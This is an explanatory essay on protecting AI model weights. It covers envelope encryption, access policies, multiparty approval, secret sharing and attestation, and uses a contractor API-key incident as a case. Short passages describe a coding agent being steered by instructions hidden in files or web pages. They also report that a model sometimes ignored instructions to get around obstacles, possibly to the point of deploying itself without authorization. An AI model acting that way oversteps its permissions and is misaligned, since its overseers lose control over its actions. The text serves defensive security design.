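Encryption can separate permission to read a file from permission to decrypt it. In envelope encryption, a program encrypts the weights with a 32-byte data key. A key management system then encrypts the data key with a second key, which never leaves that system. The program stores the encrypted data key next to the encrypted weights and erases the unencrypted copy of the key.

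To load the model, the serving program fetches the terabyte of encrypted weights and the small encrypted data key stored beside them. It sends the key and its own certificate, but not the weights, to the key management system. The key management system checks the policy, decrypts the data key and returns it, and the program decrypts the weights in its own memory. The storage system never has the readable key, so an attacker who takes it over gets only encrypted data.

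The developer can create a separate outer key for each model, so that a mistake with one model's key doesn't expose the others. It can also create separate keys for each purpose, such as serving, research, evaluation and backup. Disabling the research key stops research access within moments without disrupting service to customers. The log also shows the purpose of each decryption.

Separate keys for separate purposes give less protection than they seem to. If serving and research read the same stored file, the file has one data key, which the developer has encrypted once under each of two outer keys. Anyone who obtains the data key through research can decrypt the file used to serve customers. Separation requires a copy for each purpose, encrypted with its own data key, so a one-terabyte model with four purposes needs four terabytes of storage. Even then, stealing and decrypting any one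 copy gives a thief the weights.

Envelope encryption also simplifies some maintenance. To replace an outer key, the developer re-encrypts only the 32-byte data key, not the terabyte of weights, although this does not help if the data key itself has leaked. Destroying the outer key makes every copy that depends on it unreadable, including forgotten backups, but does not affect a readable checkpoint on a training machine's own disk. Since destroying the key effectively deletes the model, permission to destroy it should be grouped with permission to delete the weights.

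Once an authorized program has decrypted the weights, anyone who can take the copy in its memory can use it. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about hardware-shielded processing, which secures the place where a model runs but not a working copy that leaves it. The paper proposes damaging the model so that a copy is useless without a missing piece. The method picks a small set of weights with a large effect on the answers, records their positions and values as the "key", and sets them to zero in the main file. Putting the values back restores the model. Later fine-tuning changes only the weights in the key, so the rest of the file stays the same and the protection still works after the update.

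On a benchmark that requires sorting images into 100 categories, the method reduced accuracy without the key to 1.02 percent, about what guessing would achieve. Models locked with earlier methods could still reach 87 percent without the key. The test models were far smaller than a trillion-parameter model, and the assumed attacker has only limited suitable data for repairing the model. A well-funded thief with nearly all the weights of a frontier model might be able to retrain the rest. The serving program also needs the key, so an attacker inside that program gets both the key and the weights.

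### A policy for the one-terabyte model

With these parts, a policy that covers all five principals can be quite short:

1. The system refuses any request that no rule below allows.
2. Researchers on the model's project may query and evaluate it, start fine-tuning jobs and read activations through an approved tool. They must use a managed laptop in good condition.
3. The on-call engineer may restart jobs at any time. During an open incident, the engineer may have administrator rights on one named machine for up to 60 minutes, after that machine has erased its weights and keys.
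4. The serving program may load and decrypt the production copy if it is running approved code on a machine in the serving cluster. It may send out answers but not weights. The fine-tuning program and the activation tool have matching rules for their own copies.
5. The cloud partner may store encrypted files, and may repair or replace machines that hold no readable weights or keys.
6. An AI coding agent may query and evaluate the model if the researcher it works for may do so, and only for the task that the researcher gave it.
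7. The storage service may make encrypted copies inside the developer's own storage. Exporting or deleting the model, or changing this policy, takes two approvers.

No rule lets a person decrypt the weights, but the researcher can still do most of the work described earlier because programs hold the decrypted copies and return results.

Suppose a serving machine crashes at night. The cluster starts a new copy of the serving program on another machine, and the copy requests the production weights. The policy engine checks that the certificate names the serving program, that the code is an approved version and that the machine belongs to the serving cluster. Rule 4 allows the request, and the key management system decrypts the data key. No one has to wake up to approve the request, so customers wait only for the model to load.

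Ten minutes later, the on-call engineer asks for administrator rights on the machine that crashed. The machine has an open incident, and the engineer has used a hardware key on a healthy laptop. But the machine's memory still holds weights, so rule 3 blocks the request until the machine has erased them. The engineer then gets 60 minutes of access. The erasure may also destroy evidence of what caused the crash, making it harder to prevent the next one. The rule also lets an engineer who can open incidents create the condition for their own access, so it would be better to require an incident that the monitoring system has opened.

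That afternoon, a coding agent is fixing a slow evaluation script for a researcher. It finds that loading the checkpoint takes most of the time and tries to copy the file to a shared folder. Rule 6 covers only queries and evaluations, so the system refuses. The researcher can't approve the copy either, because rule 2 doesn't include copying. The agent can still finish the job by sending the test questions to an instance of the model that is already running.

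### Interpretability research

Researchers who study a model's inner workings are harder to fit into this scheme. In 2024, Anthropic planned user-friendly tools that would give researchers no direct access to weights. Tools like these can handle common experiments, such as recording activations, changing one and observing how the answer changes. But research methods change quickly, and some experiments require examining the weights themselves, for example to find out how one part of the network feeds into another. Researchers then want to run code that nobody anticipated on the machines that hold the weights.

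Anyone allowed to run arbitrary code beside the weights can, in effect, read them. The code can load any number in memory and hide it in an apparent result, such as the pixels of a chart. More specific permissions don't solve this, because the system can't tell from the outside which action the code is performing. A developer can let the code run in an isolated environment and restrict what comes out, offer smaller models for experiments that don't need the largest one, or ban interactive coding beside the weights.

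Even a tool with a fixed menu can reveal the weights if it returns enough activations. Many steps inside a model multiply a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W* to produce a new list, *y* = *Wx*. Suppose *W* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, or 100 million weights. A researcher records *x* and *y* for 10,000 inputs and arranges them as the columns of two tables, *X* and *Y*, so that *Y* = *WX*. If the inputs are sufficiently varied, *W* = *YX*⁻¹, apart from rounding errors. The recordings total 200 million numbers, twice as many as the weights they reveal. The permission to read activations therefore has to specify which parts of the model it covers and how much data the tool may return. A limit that makes reconstruction impractical would not affect a researcher who needs a few thousand numbers for a chart.

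### Fine-tuning for outside customers

A fine-tuning service is a more successful case. The customer uploads examples, the developer's program trains a changed version of the model on them, and the customer receives a name for querying that version but never holds its weights.

Many such services keep the original weights fixed and train a small add-on, called an adapter, instead of storing a full changed copy. For the table of 100 million weights, a typical adapter consists of two tables of 10,000 by 16 numbers each, or 320,000 numbers in total, about 0.3 percent of the original. The serving program loads the original once and adds the right adapter for each customer. If a customer took the adapter away, it would be nearly useless without the original model.

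If the training merges its changes into a full copy, that copy is almost as valuable to a thief as the original, so it should inherit the original's restrictions, above all the ban on export. The developer therefore has to know which model each file came from. Booth and colleagues warn that tracking the versions and ancestry of generative models is difficult, since the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning. They also note that when one organization produces a model and another hosts it, the two need to agree on who is responsible for which safeguard. Rules that rely on labels don't cover an unlabeled checkpoint, so only a default refusal such as rule 1 protects it.

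Fine-tuning also gives a customer some of the power that usually comes with holding the weights, because further training can weaken a model's refusals. The developer can screen the training examples, test the changed model before releasing it and shut it down later. Permission to fine-tune still deserves closer control than permission to query.

### Programs that act for someone else

In a 1988 article, Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a protected system folder so that it could record usage statistics. A user told the compiler to save some output to a file in that folder that held the company's billing records. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records. Hardy called this the "confused deputy" problem.

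An evaluation service can fail in the same way. To test any model, the service needs permission to load every checkpoint. The person who starts a job gives it the checkpoint's location and a folder for the results. A researcher without access to an unreleased model could give the location of that model's checkpoint, and the service would load it using its own permissions. If the service can also save the model after a test, the researcher could get a copy.

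The usual remedy is to let the service do only what both it and the caller are allowed to do. Google's short-lived tickets make this check possible by carrying the user's identity from one program to the next. In a stricter design, the caller gives the service a permission for one particular file instead of a file name, so the service has no broad rights to misuse.

An AI coding agent is especially easy to confuse because it takes instructions in the same form as the material it reads. A comment in a file or a sentence on a web page may contain a command, and the agent may carry it out with its user's permissions. The overlap rule is not enough, since the agent's user may also have broad rights. Rule 6 therefore limits the agent to two actions and a stated task, regardless of its user's permissions.

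The agent may also go too far without any attacker. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview occasionally ignores instructions and ordinary norms to get past technical obstacles. It thought it possible but unlikely that an extreme case could do serious harm, such as a model setting up its own unauthorized deployment to avoid a limit on its permissions. In the same assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that it occasionally gives the model relatively sensitive internal access. Telling the agent not to copy weights is therefore weak protection, and the storage and key management systems need to refuse the request themselves.

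### The contractor API-key case

In April 2026, Anthropic received an outside tip that contractors were using its models without permission. It described the incident that August in its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose. According to The Next Web, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose workers rate and annotate model answers, had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) gives the same account of the key and the two weeks.

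Nobody took any weights, and the contractors did not reach customer data or break into Anthropic's core networks. Controls on copying, exporting or decrypting the weights would have made no difference, because the contractors did not need to do any of these. The serving program loaded the weights as intended and answered the questions it received.

Like a thief with the weights, the contractors could use Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block biological weapons questions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic reviewed the logs and considered the risk low. He agrees that biological misuse was unlikely and worries far more about distillation, which means training another model on the answers. Two weeks of answers can't reproduce a trillion weights exactly, but they could pass on some of what makes the model valuable.

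Because the weights stayed out of reach, Anthropic could cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and close the route the same day. It could not have cut off access to a copy of the weights on someone else's machines. However, Anthropic took several weeks to find out about the access, and did so through a tip from outside the company.

Using a model therefore needs its own granular permissions. An API key could be limited to the models in a contractor's assignment, to requests from the vendor's platform and to the length of a shift. How much these limits would have helped depends on the flaw, since a flaw that lets someone issue new keys can get around limits on the old ones. A separate check at the model, comparing each caller with a list of people cleared for Mythos Preview, would have been harder to bypass.

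SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in the same month that Anthropic was investigating a claim of unauthorized access to Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment. Members of an online forum had reportedly used the credentials of one member, who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. They combined these with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company, to locate the model. This may be the same incident as the one in the *Risk Report*, but that is not certain. If the report is accurate, people with no connection to the job used an employee's valid credentials, and a check on the device and the assigned task could catch that kind of misuse.

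## Approval by more than one party

Under rule 7 of the example policy, two people must approve before anyone can export or delete the one-terabyte model or change the rules. This is multiparty authorization, which requires at least two separate authorized parties to approve an action. When exactly two are required, it is usually called two-party or dual authorization. A dishonest researcher, or a thief with the researcher's account and laptop, can pass every check on accounts, devices and software, but if a second person must approve, they also have to deceive or corrupt that person.

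### Definitions

The standard definition of dual authorization is control AC-3(2) in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US government's main catalogue of security controls. An organization that adopts AC-3(2) must enforce approval by two authorized people for the privileged commands and other actions it selects. Because the organization makes the selection, a company could truthfully claim to meet AC-3(2) while applying it to only one unused command. Evaluating such a claim therefore requires knowing which actions the company selected.

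NIST's online glossary defines *dual authorization* as requiring two people, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorized steps in the task. A colleague who clicks "approve" without understanding the request doesn't meet this definition, although most software would accept the approval.

Thiergart and colleagues include AC-3(2) in their draft SL5 standard, emphasizing operations that involve the most sensitive models or the keys protecting them. They also require at least one of the two people in any weight operation to be a custodian, someone at the highest of five sensitivity levels for staff. A custodian fills in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances, and the company interviews the custodian and their references. The company repeats this screening every 13 months, monitors the custodian's work intensively and restricts what they may do after leaving. Only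 custodians may go unescorted into the rooms that hold protected systems, and two authorized people must be present there at all times.

Thiergart and colleagues justify dual authorization partly on the grounds that a company can't investigate its staff the way a government can. But the custodian rule also relies on private vetting, and they leave open whether such vetting can be good enough without government help.

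Several other controls sound similar but leave a dishonest researcher with different options:

| Control | What it requires | What the researcher can still do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | One person proves their identity in two ways, such as a password and a hardware key | Anything the account permits |
| Separation of duties | Different people carry out different parts of a process | Misuse their own part |
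| Split knowledge | Each holder has a piece of a key that reveals nothing about the whole | Withhold their piece |
| Multiparty computation | Several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs | Withhold or falsify their input |
| Multiparty authorization | At least two people approve the same action | Anything the rule doesn't cover |

Separation of duties is easy to confuse with multiparty authorization. For example, NIST says that staff who administer access controls should not also administer the audit logs. Under that rule, an access administrator could still grant themselves access alone, but couldn't erase the record of it. Under multiparty authorization, a second person would have to approve the grant.

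Multiparty authorization governs who may use a key, which is a separate question from who holds it, the concern of split knowledge. The payment-card industry's security standard requires both split knowledge and dual control, a form of multiparty authorization, when staff handle unencrypted keys by hand. The copy published by SECURITM defines split knowledge as each person knowing only their own component of the key, and dual control as two or more people having to authenticate before anyone uses it. A key management system that holds a complete key and requires two approvals to use it has dual control without split knowledge.

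### A two-party request

In 2024, Anthropic planned to require an employee's approval for temporary access to weights. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with the release of the model Claude Opus 4, describes the system in operation and says that it covers any employee who needs access to model weights.

Suppose the researcher wants to run an experiment that the approved activation tool can't handle and has to examine part of the weights directly. Under Anthropic's system, the request goes through four steps:

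1. The researcher authenticates with a physical security key.
2. The researcher gives a justification.
3. A second party authorizes the request at the time the researcher makes it.
4. The system grants permission for a limited period, after which it expires automatically.

The security key stops someone who has only stolen the researcher's password. The justification gives the second party something to judge and leaves a record that an auditor can compare with what the researcher did. Approval at the time of the request matters because a manager who approved "interpretability work" in January could not have known about a request made at three in the morning in June. Expiry means that few people have live access at any moment, so the security team has fewer accounts to watch and, according to Anthropic, the compromise of any one account is less likely to expose the weights.

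Anthropic doesn't specify who may act as the second party, how long permission lasts or what the second party sees before deciding. A company that builds such a system has to settle these points, and careless choices can undo the control. For example, the software may count an engineer's ordinary and administrator accounts as two parties. A coding agent that works for the researcher shouldn't count as a second party, since it acts on the researcher's authority. The approver also needs a healthy laptop and a security key, or a thief could take over the approver's account more easily than the researcher's.

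The approval should also name the exact action, such as "read layer 12 of this checkpoint, on this research machine, for 60 minutes", so that the enforcement point can check it. If the system then opens the whole checkpoint directory, it gives access that the approver never reviewed.

The serving program can't wait for people to approve each load of the weights. Instead, two people can approve the program's code and the rule that lets it read the weights, and the system then allows each load that matches what they approved. One such approval may cover thousands of loads, so it deserves more scrutiny than a researcher's request for an hour of access.

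### Changes to code, policy and keys

A two-party rule for reading the weights gives little protection if one person can get around it without filing a request for them. An engineer who can edit the serving program without a second person's approval could make it send the weights somewhere else, because the program already has access to them. An administrator who can edit the policy could remove the rule or add a friend to the list of approvers. Someone who manages the keys could let another account use the decryption key.

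The same rule therefore has to cover everything that can change the outcome of a request:

- the code of every program that reads the weights;
- the access policy and the list of approvers;
- the keys and the permissions to use them;
- the software that counts approvals;
- the audit logs, which would show what someone did.

NIST has a separate control for changes, CM-5(4), which requires two qualified people to approve and implement a change. Both must have the expertise to determine whether it correctly carries out what the organization approved, and both are accountable for it. Someone who reviews a change to the key management system therefore has to understand key management, which shrinks the pool of possible reviewers.

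For code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic requires extra reviews on some changes and a cryptographic signature on every commit (a recorded change to the code). It assigns teams to critical parts of the code and requires outside partners to use multi-party code review too. The signature identifies whose key signed the change, and the review is supposed to establish that the change is safe. Since only some changes need the extra review, an attacker could try to get a dangerous change classified as routine.

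The code that a reviewer approves must also be the code that the machine runs. In 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression program that many Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had worked on the project for more than two years and had earned the right to publish releases. Part of the attack was in a build script that came with the release package but wasn't in the public source code, so someone who reviewed only the source code would have missed that part. A developer can guard against this by having an automated system build the program from the reviewed source, and by letting a program read the weights only if its hash matches that build.

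One administrator may have full control while installing the two-party system, because its protections are not yet in place. A company can have several people witness the setup and then remove the account used for it. Every system also accumulates exceptions. In 2025, Anthropic was still working on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls in general. An exception that lets one person reach the weights removes the two-party requirement for that person and for anyone who takes over their account. NIST does, however, allow an audited override for emergencies.

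### Splitting a key

If a program counts approvals, someone who rewrites the program can remove the requirement. Cryptography can instead build the requirement into the key. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) opens with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up documents so that any six of them, but no fewer, can open the cabinet. Ordinary locks would require at least 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, while Shamir's scheme requires each scientist to carry only one number.

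A (*k*, *n*) threshold scheme divides a secret into *n* pieces, called shares, so that any *k* of them recover the secret while *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it. If any two of three shares should be enough, each share is a point on a straight line, because two points determine a line and one does not.

Suppose the secret is 5 and all arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The developer picks a random slope from 0 to 16, in this case 3, and gets the line

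f(x) = 5 + 3x (mod 17).

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. The shares are its values at 1, 2 and 3:

| Holder | x | Share f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineer | 1 | 8 |
| Research manager | 2 | 11 |
| Custodian | 3 | 14 |

If the security engineer and the research manager combine their shares, they can calculate that the line rises by 11 − 8 = 3 for each step. One step back from x = 1 gives 8 − 3 = 5, the secret. The security engineer and the custodian get the same answer, since their shares differ by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step.

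From one share, the security engineer knows only that the line has the value 8 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8. If the secret were 12, the slope would be 13, because 12 + 13 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets matches exactly one slope, and the developer was equally likely to pick any slope. The engineer therefore has a 1 in 17 chance of guessing the secret, the same as someone with no share.

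Seventeen possibilities are far too few for real use. For a 32-byte key, the developer picks a prime number larger than any such key, and each share is then about as long as the key. To require three people instead of two, the developer uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

The method protects a key much better than cutting it into pieces does. If four people each hold 8 bytes of a 32-byte key, any three of them need to search only 2⁶⁴ possibilities to find the rest, which is within reach of a well-funded attacker. The payment-card standard, in the copy published by myctrl.tools, does not count a key "simply split into two parts" as split knowledge.

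Shamir's scheme also protects against loss. If any two of three shares can recover the key, the developer can lose one share and still recover it, and a thief who steals one share learns nothing about the key. If every share were necessary, losing one would make the weights permanently unreadable, and any one holder could block all access. Shamir pointed out that a veto like this can paralyze a group. The threshold also determines how many holders it takes to destroy the key. Under a two-of-three scheme, two holders who destroy their shares in effect delete every copy of the model that depends on the key.

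The developer can replace the shares without changing the key by drawing a new line through the same secret. With a slope of 7, the shares become 12, 2 and 9. A thief who stole the old first share, 8, and later steals the new second share, 2, would calculate a secret of 14 instead of 5. However, anyone who kept the old shares 8 and 11 can still calculate 5, so the holders have to destroy the old shares.

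Shamir also described giving important people more shares, so that a company's president could sign a check alone while ordinary executives needed two others. For weights, this would bring back the single point of failure. A plain two-of-three scheme can't enforce the SL5 custodian rule, because any two holders can recover the key even if neither is a custodian. Instead, the developer can split the secret by addition, for example 5 = 9 + 13 modulo 17, then give 9 only to custodians and 13 only to research managers. Recovering the key then takes one person from each group.

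### Rules enforced by software and by mathematics

Thiergart and colleagues accept either split knowledge or an approval workflow as technical enforcement of dual authorization. The two fail in different ways.

In an approval workflow, the key management system holds the complete outer key, and a program checks that two people have approved. The program can also check their laptops, the stated task, the time and the file, and it logs the decision. But the key is in one place, so an attacker who takes over the program or extracts the key needs no approvals.

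With split knowledge, no administrator can waive the requirement, because a single share doesn't contain enough information to recover the key. However, the scheme can't require a reason or enforce a time limit. Two holders can combine their shares on a laptop outside the developer's systems and recover the key without leaving any record in the developer's logs. A holder who leaves the company still knows their share, which remains usable unless the others replace theirs.

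Combining shares also creates a complete key on some machine. Shamir described a check-signing device that reads three executives' magnetic cards, builds a temporary copy of the signature key, and destroys it after use. He noted that the device holds no secret between uses, so it doesn't need protection against inspection. But an attacker who can modify the device can make it keep the key.

Threshold cryptography lets the holders use a key without rebuilding it. Each holder computes a partial result from their own share, and combining the partial results gives the same answer as the complete key. In the example, the first two shares give the secret as 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. To multiply the secret by 4, the first holder computes 2 × 8 × 4 = 64, which leaves 13 when divided by 17, and the second computes −11 × 4 = −44, which leaves 7. These add up to 20, which leaves 3, and 5 × 4 = 20 also leaves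 3. Neither holder has shown the other a share. In this toy version, anyone who sees the 13 could work backward to the first holder's share, so real schemes use operations that nobody can feasibly reverse.

NIST's *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography* describes threshold schemes as an application of multiparty computation. They can split signing as well as decryption, according to the abstract of *Threshold Cryptography* (2026), a talk at the cryptography conference ICMC. A developer could use this to require two parties to sign any new version of the serving program. NIST (2026) published its first call for threshold schemes in January, asking for specifications, working code and test results. It was still scheduling preview talks for October, so the call had not yet produced any recommended schemes. Companies can use existing schemes in the meantime, but they have less official guidance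 than for ordinary encryption.

Even a perfect threshold scheme protects only the key it splits, which in envelope encryption is the outer key. The serving program still needs the whole data key. After two parties have helped to decrypt the data key, anyone who copies it from the program's memory can decrypt the stored file without their approval. A developer would therefore do best to combine a workflow that checks and logs each request with a split outer key that makes the workflow hard to bypass. One share could belong to a service that uses it only for a machine that has proved what software it is running.

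### How much protection a second person adds

Nobody has published reliable rates for how often attackers compromise the staff of AI developers, so the following figures are illustrative. Suppose each person has a 1 percent chance per year of being compromised through a stolen account, bribery or threats. If an attacker needs one particular person to reach the weights, the yearly risk is 1 percent.

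If two particular people each have a 1 percent chance of being compromised in a year, and the two compromises are independent, an attacker who needs both has a 0.01 percent chance of getting them that year. This is a hundred times lower than the risk for one person.

The risks of two approvers being compromised are rarely independent. Colleagues may use the same model of laptop, sign in through the same identity provider and open the same malicious attachment. If each approver has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, and 10 percent of the compromises that reach one also reach the other, the chance that both are compromised is 0.1 percent. The second approver then cuts the risk by a factor of ten, instead of the hundred that independence would give. A third approver wouldn't help much if the same flaw affects all three laptops. Choosing an approver from another team who uses a different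 kind of device would help more.

A larger pool of eligible approvers also increases the risk. If each of 50 approvers has an independent 1 percent chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5 percent. If a thief who has taken over the researcher's account can choose any of the 50 as the second party, the risk from that account is about 0.4 percent, compared with 0.01 percent if only one person could approve.

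Many companies would let the same people both request and approve access. An attacker then needs any two of them, and a pool of 50 contains 1,225 possible pairs. The calculation below again assumes independent compromises. In its last column, the system assigns each request to a random member of the pool, and each compromised member tries once:

| People in the pool | At least one compromised | At least two compromised | A compromised approver receives a compromised member's request |
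|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% | 0.5% |

When people in a large pool choose their own approvers, the risk is 8.9 percent, compared with 1 percent for a single trusted person. The comparison is a little unfair, since a company with 50 researchers and no approval rule would face a 39.5 percent chance that at least one of them is compromised. But it shows why "two people must approve" is an incomplete description of a control. Assigning approvers at random greatly reduces the risk in a large pool, and an attacker's request may also reach an honest colleague and alert them.

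All these figures assume that an honest approver refuses every bad request. If a thief controls the researcher's account and the approver lets through 95 percent of bad requests, the risk is 0.95 percent, almost as high as without an approver.

### Rubber-stamping

People who approve many similar requests tend to stop reading them. Nearly all the requests are legitimate, refusing one annoys a colleague, and approving one almost never has visible consequences.

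The custody of nuclear weapons provides a well-documented example. In August 2007, US Air Force crews loaded six cruise missiles carrying live nuclear warheads onto a bomber in North Dakota and flew them to Louisiana, believing the warheads were dummies. The crews that took the missiles out of storage, moved them, loaded them and flew them should all have noticed. The navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, which carried dummies. Nobody realized the mistake for about 36 hours. Each crew could assume that the one before it had checked, so the extra checks added less protection than they seemed to.

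A company can reduce the habit of approving requests without careful review by sending approvers fewer requests. At 15 minutes each, ten requests a week take two and a half hours to review carefully. Five hundred take 125 hours, the work of about three full-time employees, and most companies would let the reviews get shorter. Tools that let researchers work without reading the weights reduce the number of requests, so they also help approvers review the remaining ones carefully.

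### Approvers who cannot judge the request

Careful approvers can still be wrong, and two people with the same misunderstanding provide little more protection than one. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to Revlon's lenders and sent them almost $900 million instead. Staff had to change three settings in the bank's software to keep the loan's principal inside the bank, but they changed only one. All three people required to approve the payment believed that this was enough. Two years later, an appeals court ruled in the bank's favor over the money that lenders had kept, but a developer wouldn't have that remedy for weights.

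Interpretability requests can be just as hard to judge. A security engineer may not know whether an experiment needs all the weights of a layer, and the researcher's closest colleague, who does know, may be too friendly to refuse. An approver from the same field but a different team is a reasonable compromise. The SL5 custodian may understand security better than the research, so the other approver has to judge the technical need.

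The request form can calculate what the permission allows and state it in plain terms, such as "this job could copy the complete model to a machine outside the weight enclave". The approver then compares the effect with the stated purpose. At Citibank, a screen that showed "this will send $900 million to outside lenders" would probably have prevented the mistake.

### Collusion and coercion

The case for requiring two approvers rests on the assumption that dishonest pairs are rare. The Missouri Office of Administration's guideline *Separation of Duties* states, as a general principle rather than a measured result, that collusion is much less likely than one person misbehaving alone. That is plausible, because a would-be thief has to reveal the plan to a colleague who may report it. But pairs do sometimes collude for years. In 2018, India's Punjab National Bank reported a fraud of about $1.8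 billion. According to the bank, two employees at a Mumbai branch had issued unauthorized guarantees over an international messaging network without entering them in the bank's records.

NIST recommends rotating dual authorization duties to reduce collusion. Rotation prevents a permanent pair from forming, and random assignment stops a researcher from sending an access request to a friend. Rotation works best within a small, well-vetted pool, since each additional member is another person an attacker could recruit. But if the pool is too small, its members get to know each other and an outsider can work out who they are.

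Anthropic's two-party control, as the company has described it, seems aimed mainly at stolen accounts. In 2025, and again in its 2026 assessment, Anthropic put insiders who can request access out of scope, and they are the system's intended users. The second approver may still stop some of them, but the company doesn't claim to be protected against them.

An honest approver may also act under threat. The physical threats Anthropic considered include coercing employees to assist in an attack. With two-party control, the attacker has to threaten two people at about the same time, preferably without either raising an alarm. The company can make this harder by keeping the day's approver secret and by giving staff a duress signal, such as a code that appears to approve the request while alerting security.

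A compulsory delay helps against both collusion and coercion. If an export takes effect 24 hours after approval and the system notifies the whole pool at once, any other member can cancel it in the meantime. A colluding pair then has to keep everyone else from noticing, and a kidnapper has to hold the approver for a day. Delay suits exports, policy changes and new keys, which a company can usually plan ahead. It would be much more frustrating for a researcher in the middle of an experiment.

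Auditors can later compare each approval with an independent record of what the researcher did. At Punjab National Bank, a routine comparison of the messages with the bank's books might have exposed the fraud much earlier. An audit comes too late to prevent a theft of weights, but it can identify an accomplice before a second theft, and people who expect an audit may be less willing to take part in one.

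Audits can also show whether approvers are paying attention. The security team can submit fake requests that approvers should refuse, such as an export with an implausible reason, and measure what share they catch. This would be much more informative than the refusal rate for real requests, which could be low either because researchers make sensible requests or because nobody reads them. Anthropic does not report a refusal rate for its two-party control.

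## Proving what hardware and software is asking

The serving program loads the one-terabyte model with no person involved, so the key management system relies on the program's certificate, which depends on a report from the cluster software. Anyone who controls the cluster software, or the machine it runs on, can get a certificate for a program that copies the weights instead of serving them. The cloud partner owns the machines, so its administrators could do this without breaking into anything.

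Attestation lets a remote party decide whether to release a secret without relying on the cluster software. A processor signs a statement about its own identity and the software it has loaded, and the remote party checks the statement before releasing the secret. In attested key release, the secret is the key that decrypts the weights, and it goes only to a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. Vendors call this approach confidential computing.

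### Measuring a machine as it starts

A malicious program can report an honest program's hash, so attestation relies on the order in which software starts. Each piece of software computes and records the hash of the next piece before starting it, a step called measurement.

Nothing measures the first piece of the chain, called the root of trust, so everyone who relies on the chain has to trust it outright. In a server processor, the root of trust usually consists of start-up code that nobody can change after manufacture and a private signing key that stays inside the chip.

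*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes how software can be measured in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, a small program that starts the operating system. The bootloader measures the kernel, the operating system's core, and the kernel can then measure an application. No layer may alter what the previous layer recorded. RFC 9334 is the main reference on attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards.

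Many machines keep the record in a register that software can add to but not overwrite. To add a measurement, the hardware hashes the old value together with the new fingerprint and stores the result. A toy version replaces the hash with arithmetic, multiplying the old value by 5, adding the fingerprint, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97.

| Layer | Fingerprint | Register afterward |
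|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 4 | 4 |
| Bootloader | 7 | 27 |
| Kernel | 2 | 40 |
| Serving program | 9 | 15 |

If an attacker changes the bootloader and its fingerprint becomes 8, the register goes through 28 and 45 and ends at 40 instead of 15. A malicious bootloader can report false fingerprints for the later layers, but it can't remove its own, which the firmware added before starting it. In the toy version, the bootloader could still bring the register back to 15 by reporting 81 as the fingerprint of the serving program. With a real hash function, nobody has a practical way to find such a number.

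On an ordinary server, this chain includes the partner's operating system and the software that divides the machine into virtual machines. Recent AMD and Intel processors can leave both out. The processor measures the starting contents of one virtual machine directly, encrypts its memory and stops the rest of the machine from reading it. The developer then doesn't have to approve the partner's software to keep the weights secret.

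Each GPU needs its own evidence, because the weights end up in its memory. Intel advises checking the processor and the GPU together, since the processor's TEE establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data that flows to it.

A measurement covers only what the chain hashed. NVIDIA, whose GPUs most of these systems use, warns that settings supplied from outside the virtual machine can be manipulated unless the developer seals them. If the serving program has a setting that logs the contents of memory, an attacker could switch it on without changing the measurement. Interpreters cause a similar problem. An approved copy of Python has the same hash whichever script it runs, so the developer has to measure the scripts too.

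### From evidence to a decision

Birkholz and colleagues divide the work among several roles, one of which may take several machines and one machine may take on several roles:

| Role | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The virtual machine and its GPUs |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with approved values and issues a result | An attestation service |
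| Relying party | Uses the result to make a decision | The key broker, which releases keys |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware | The chip manufacturers |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved fingerprints | The developer for its own software, NVIDIA for the GPU's |

The manufacturer's endorsement shows that a chip is genuine, but anyone can buy a genuine chip. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a company wouldn't let every healthy laptop from one manufacturer onto its network. The key broker should likewise check both that the requesting machine is sound and that it is one of the partner's listed machines.

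A signed report also needs proof that it is recent. Otherwise, an attacker could record a report from a machine running approved software in March and send it again in June from a machine running something else. The verifier therefore sends a nonce, an unpredictable single-use number, and the hardware includes it in what it signs. The March report lacks the June nonce, so the verifier rejects it. Signed timestamps also work, but Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no trusted clock of their own.

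The nonce proves only that the signature is recent. A virtual machine that started in January still has January's measurements in June, and an attacker may have taken it over in between.

Either the relying party or the attester can send the evidence to the verifier. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the background-check model, the relying party forwards it. In their passport model, the attester first gets a signed result from the verifier and then presents that result wherever it needs to. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a commercial service that uses both models. On its AMD machines, software on the customer's side sends a fresh nonce and checks the evidence itself. On its Intel machines, a service run by Intel issues tokens that last a few minutes. Cohere's service protects customers' questions and answers rather than weights, but the same choice arises for a key broker.

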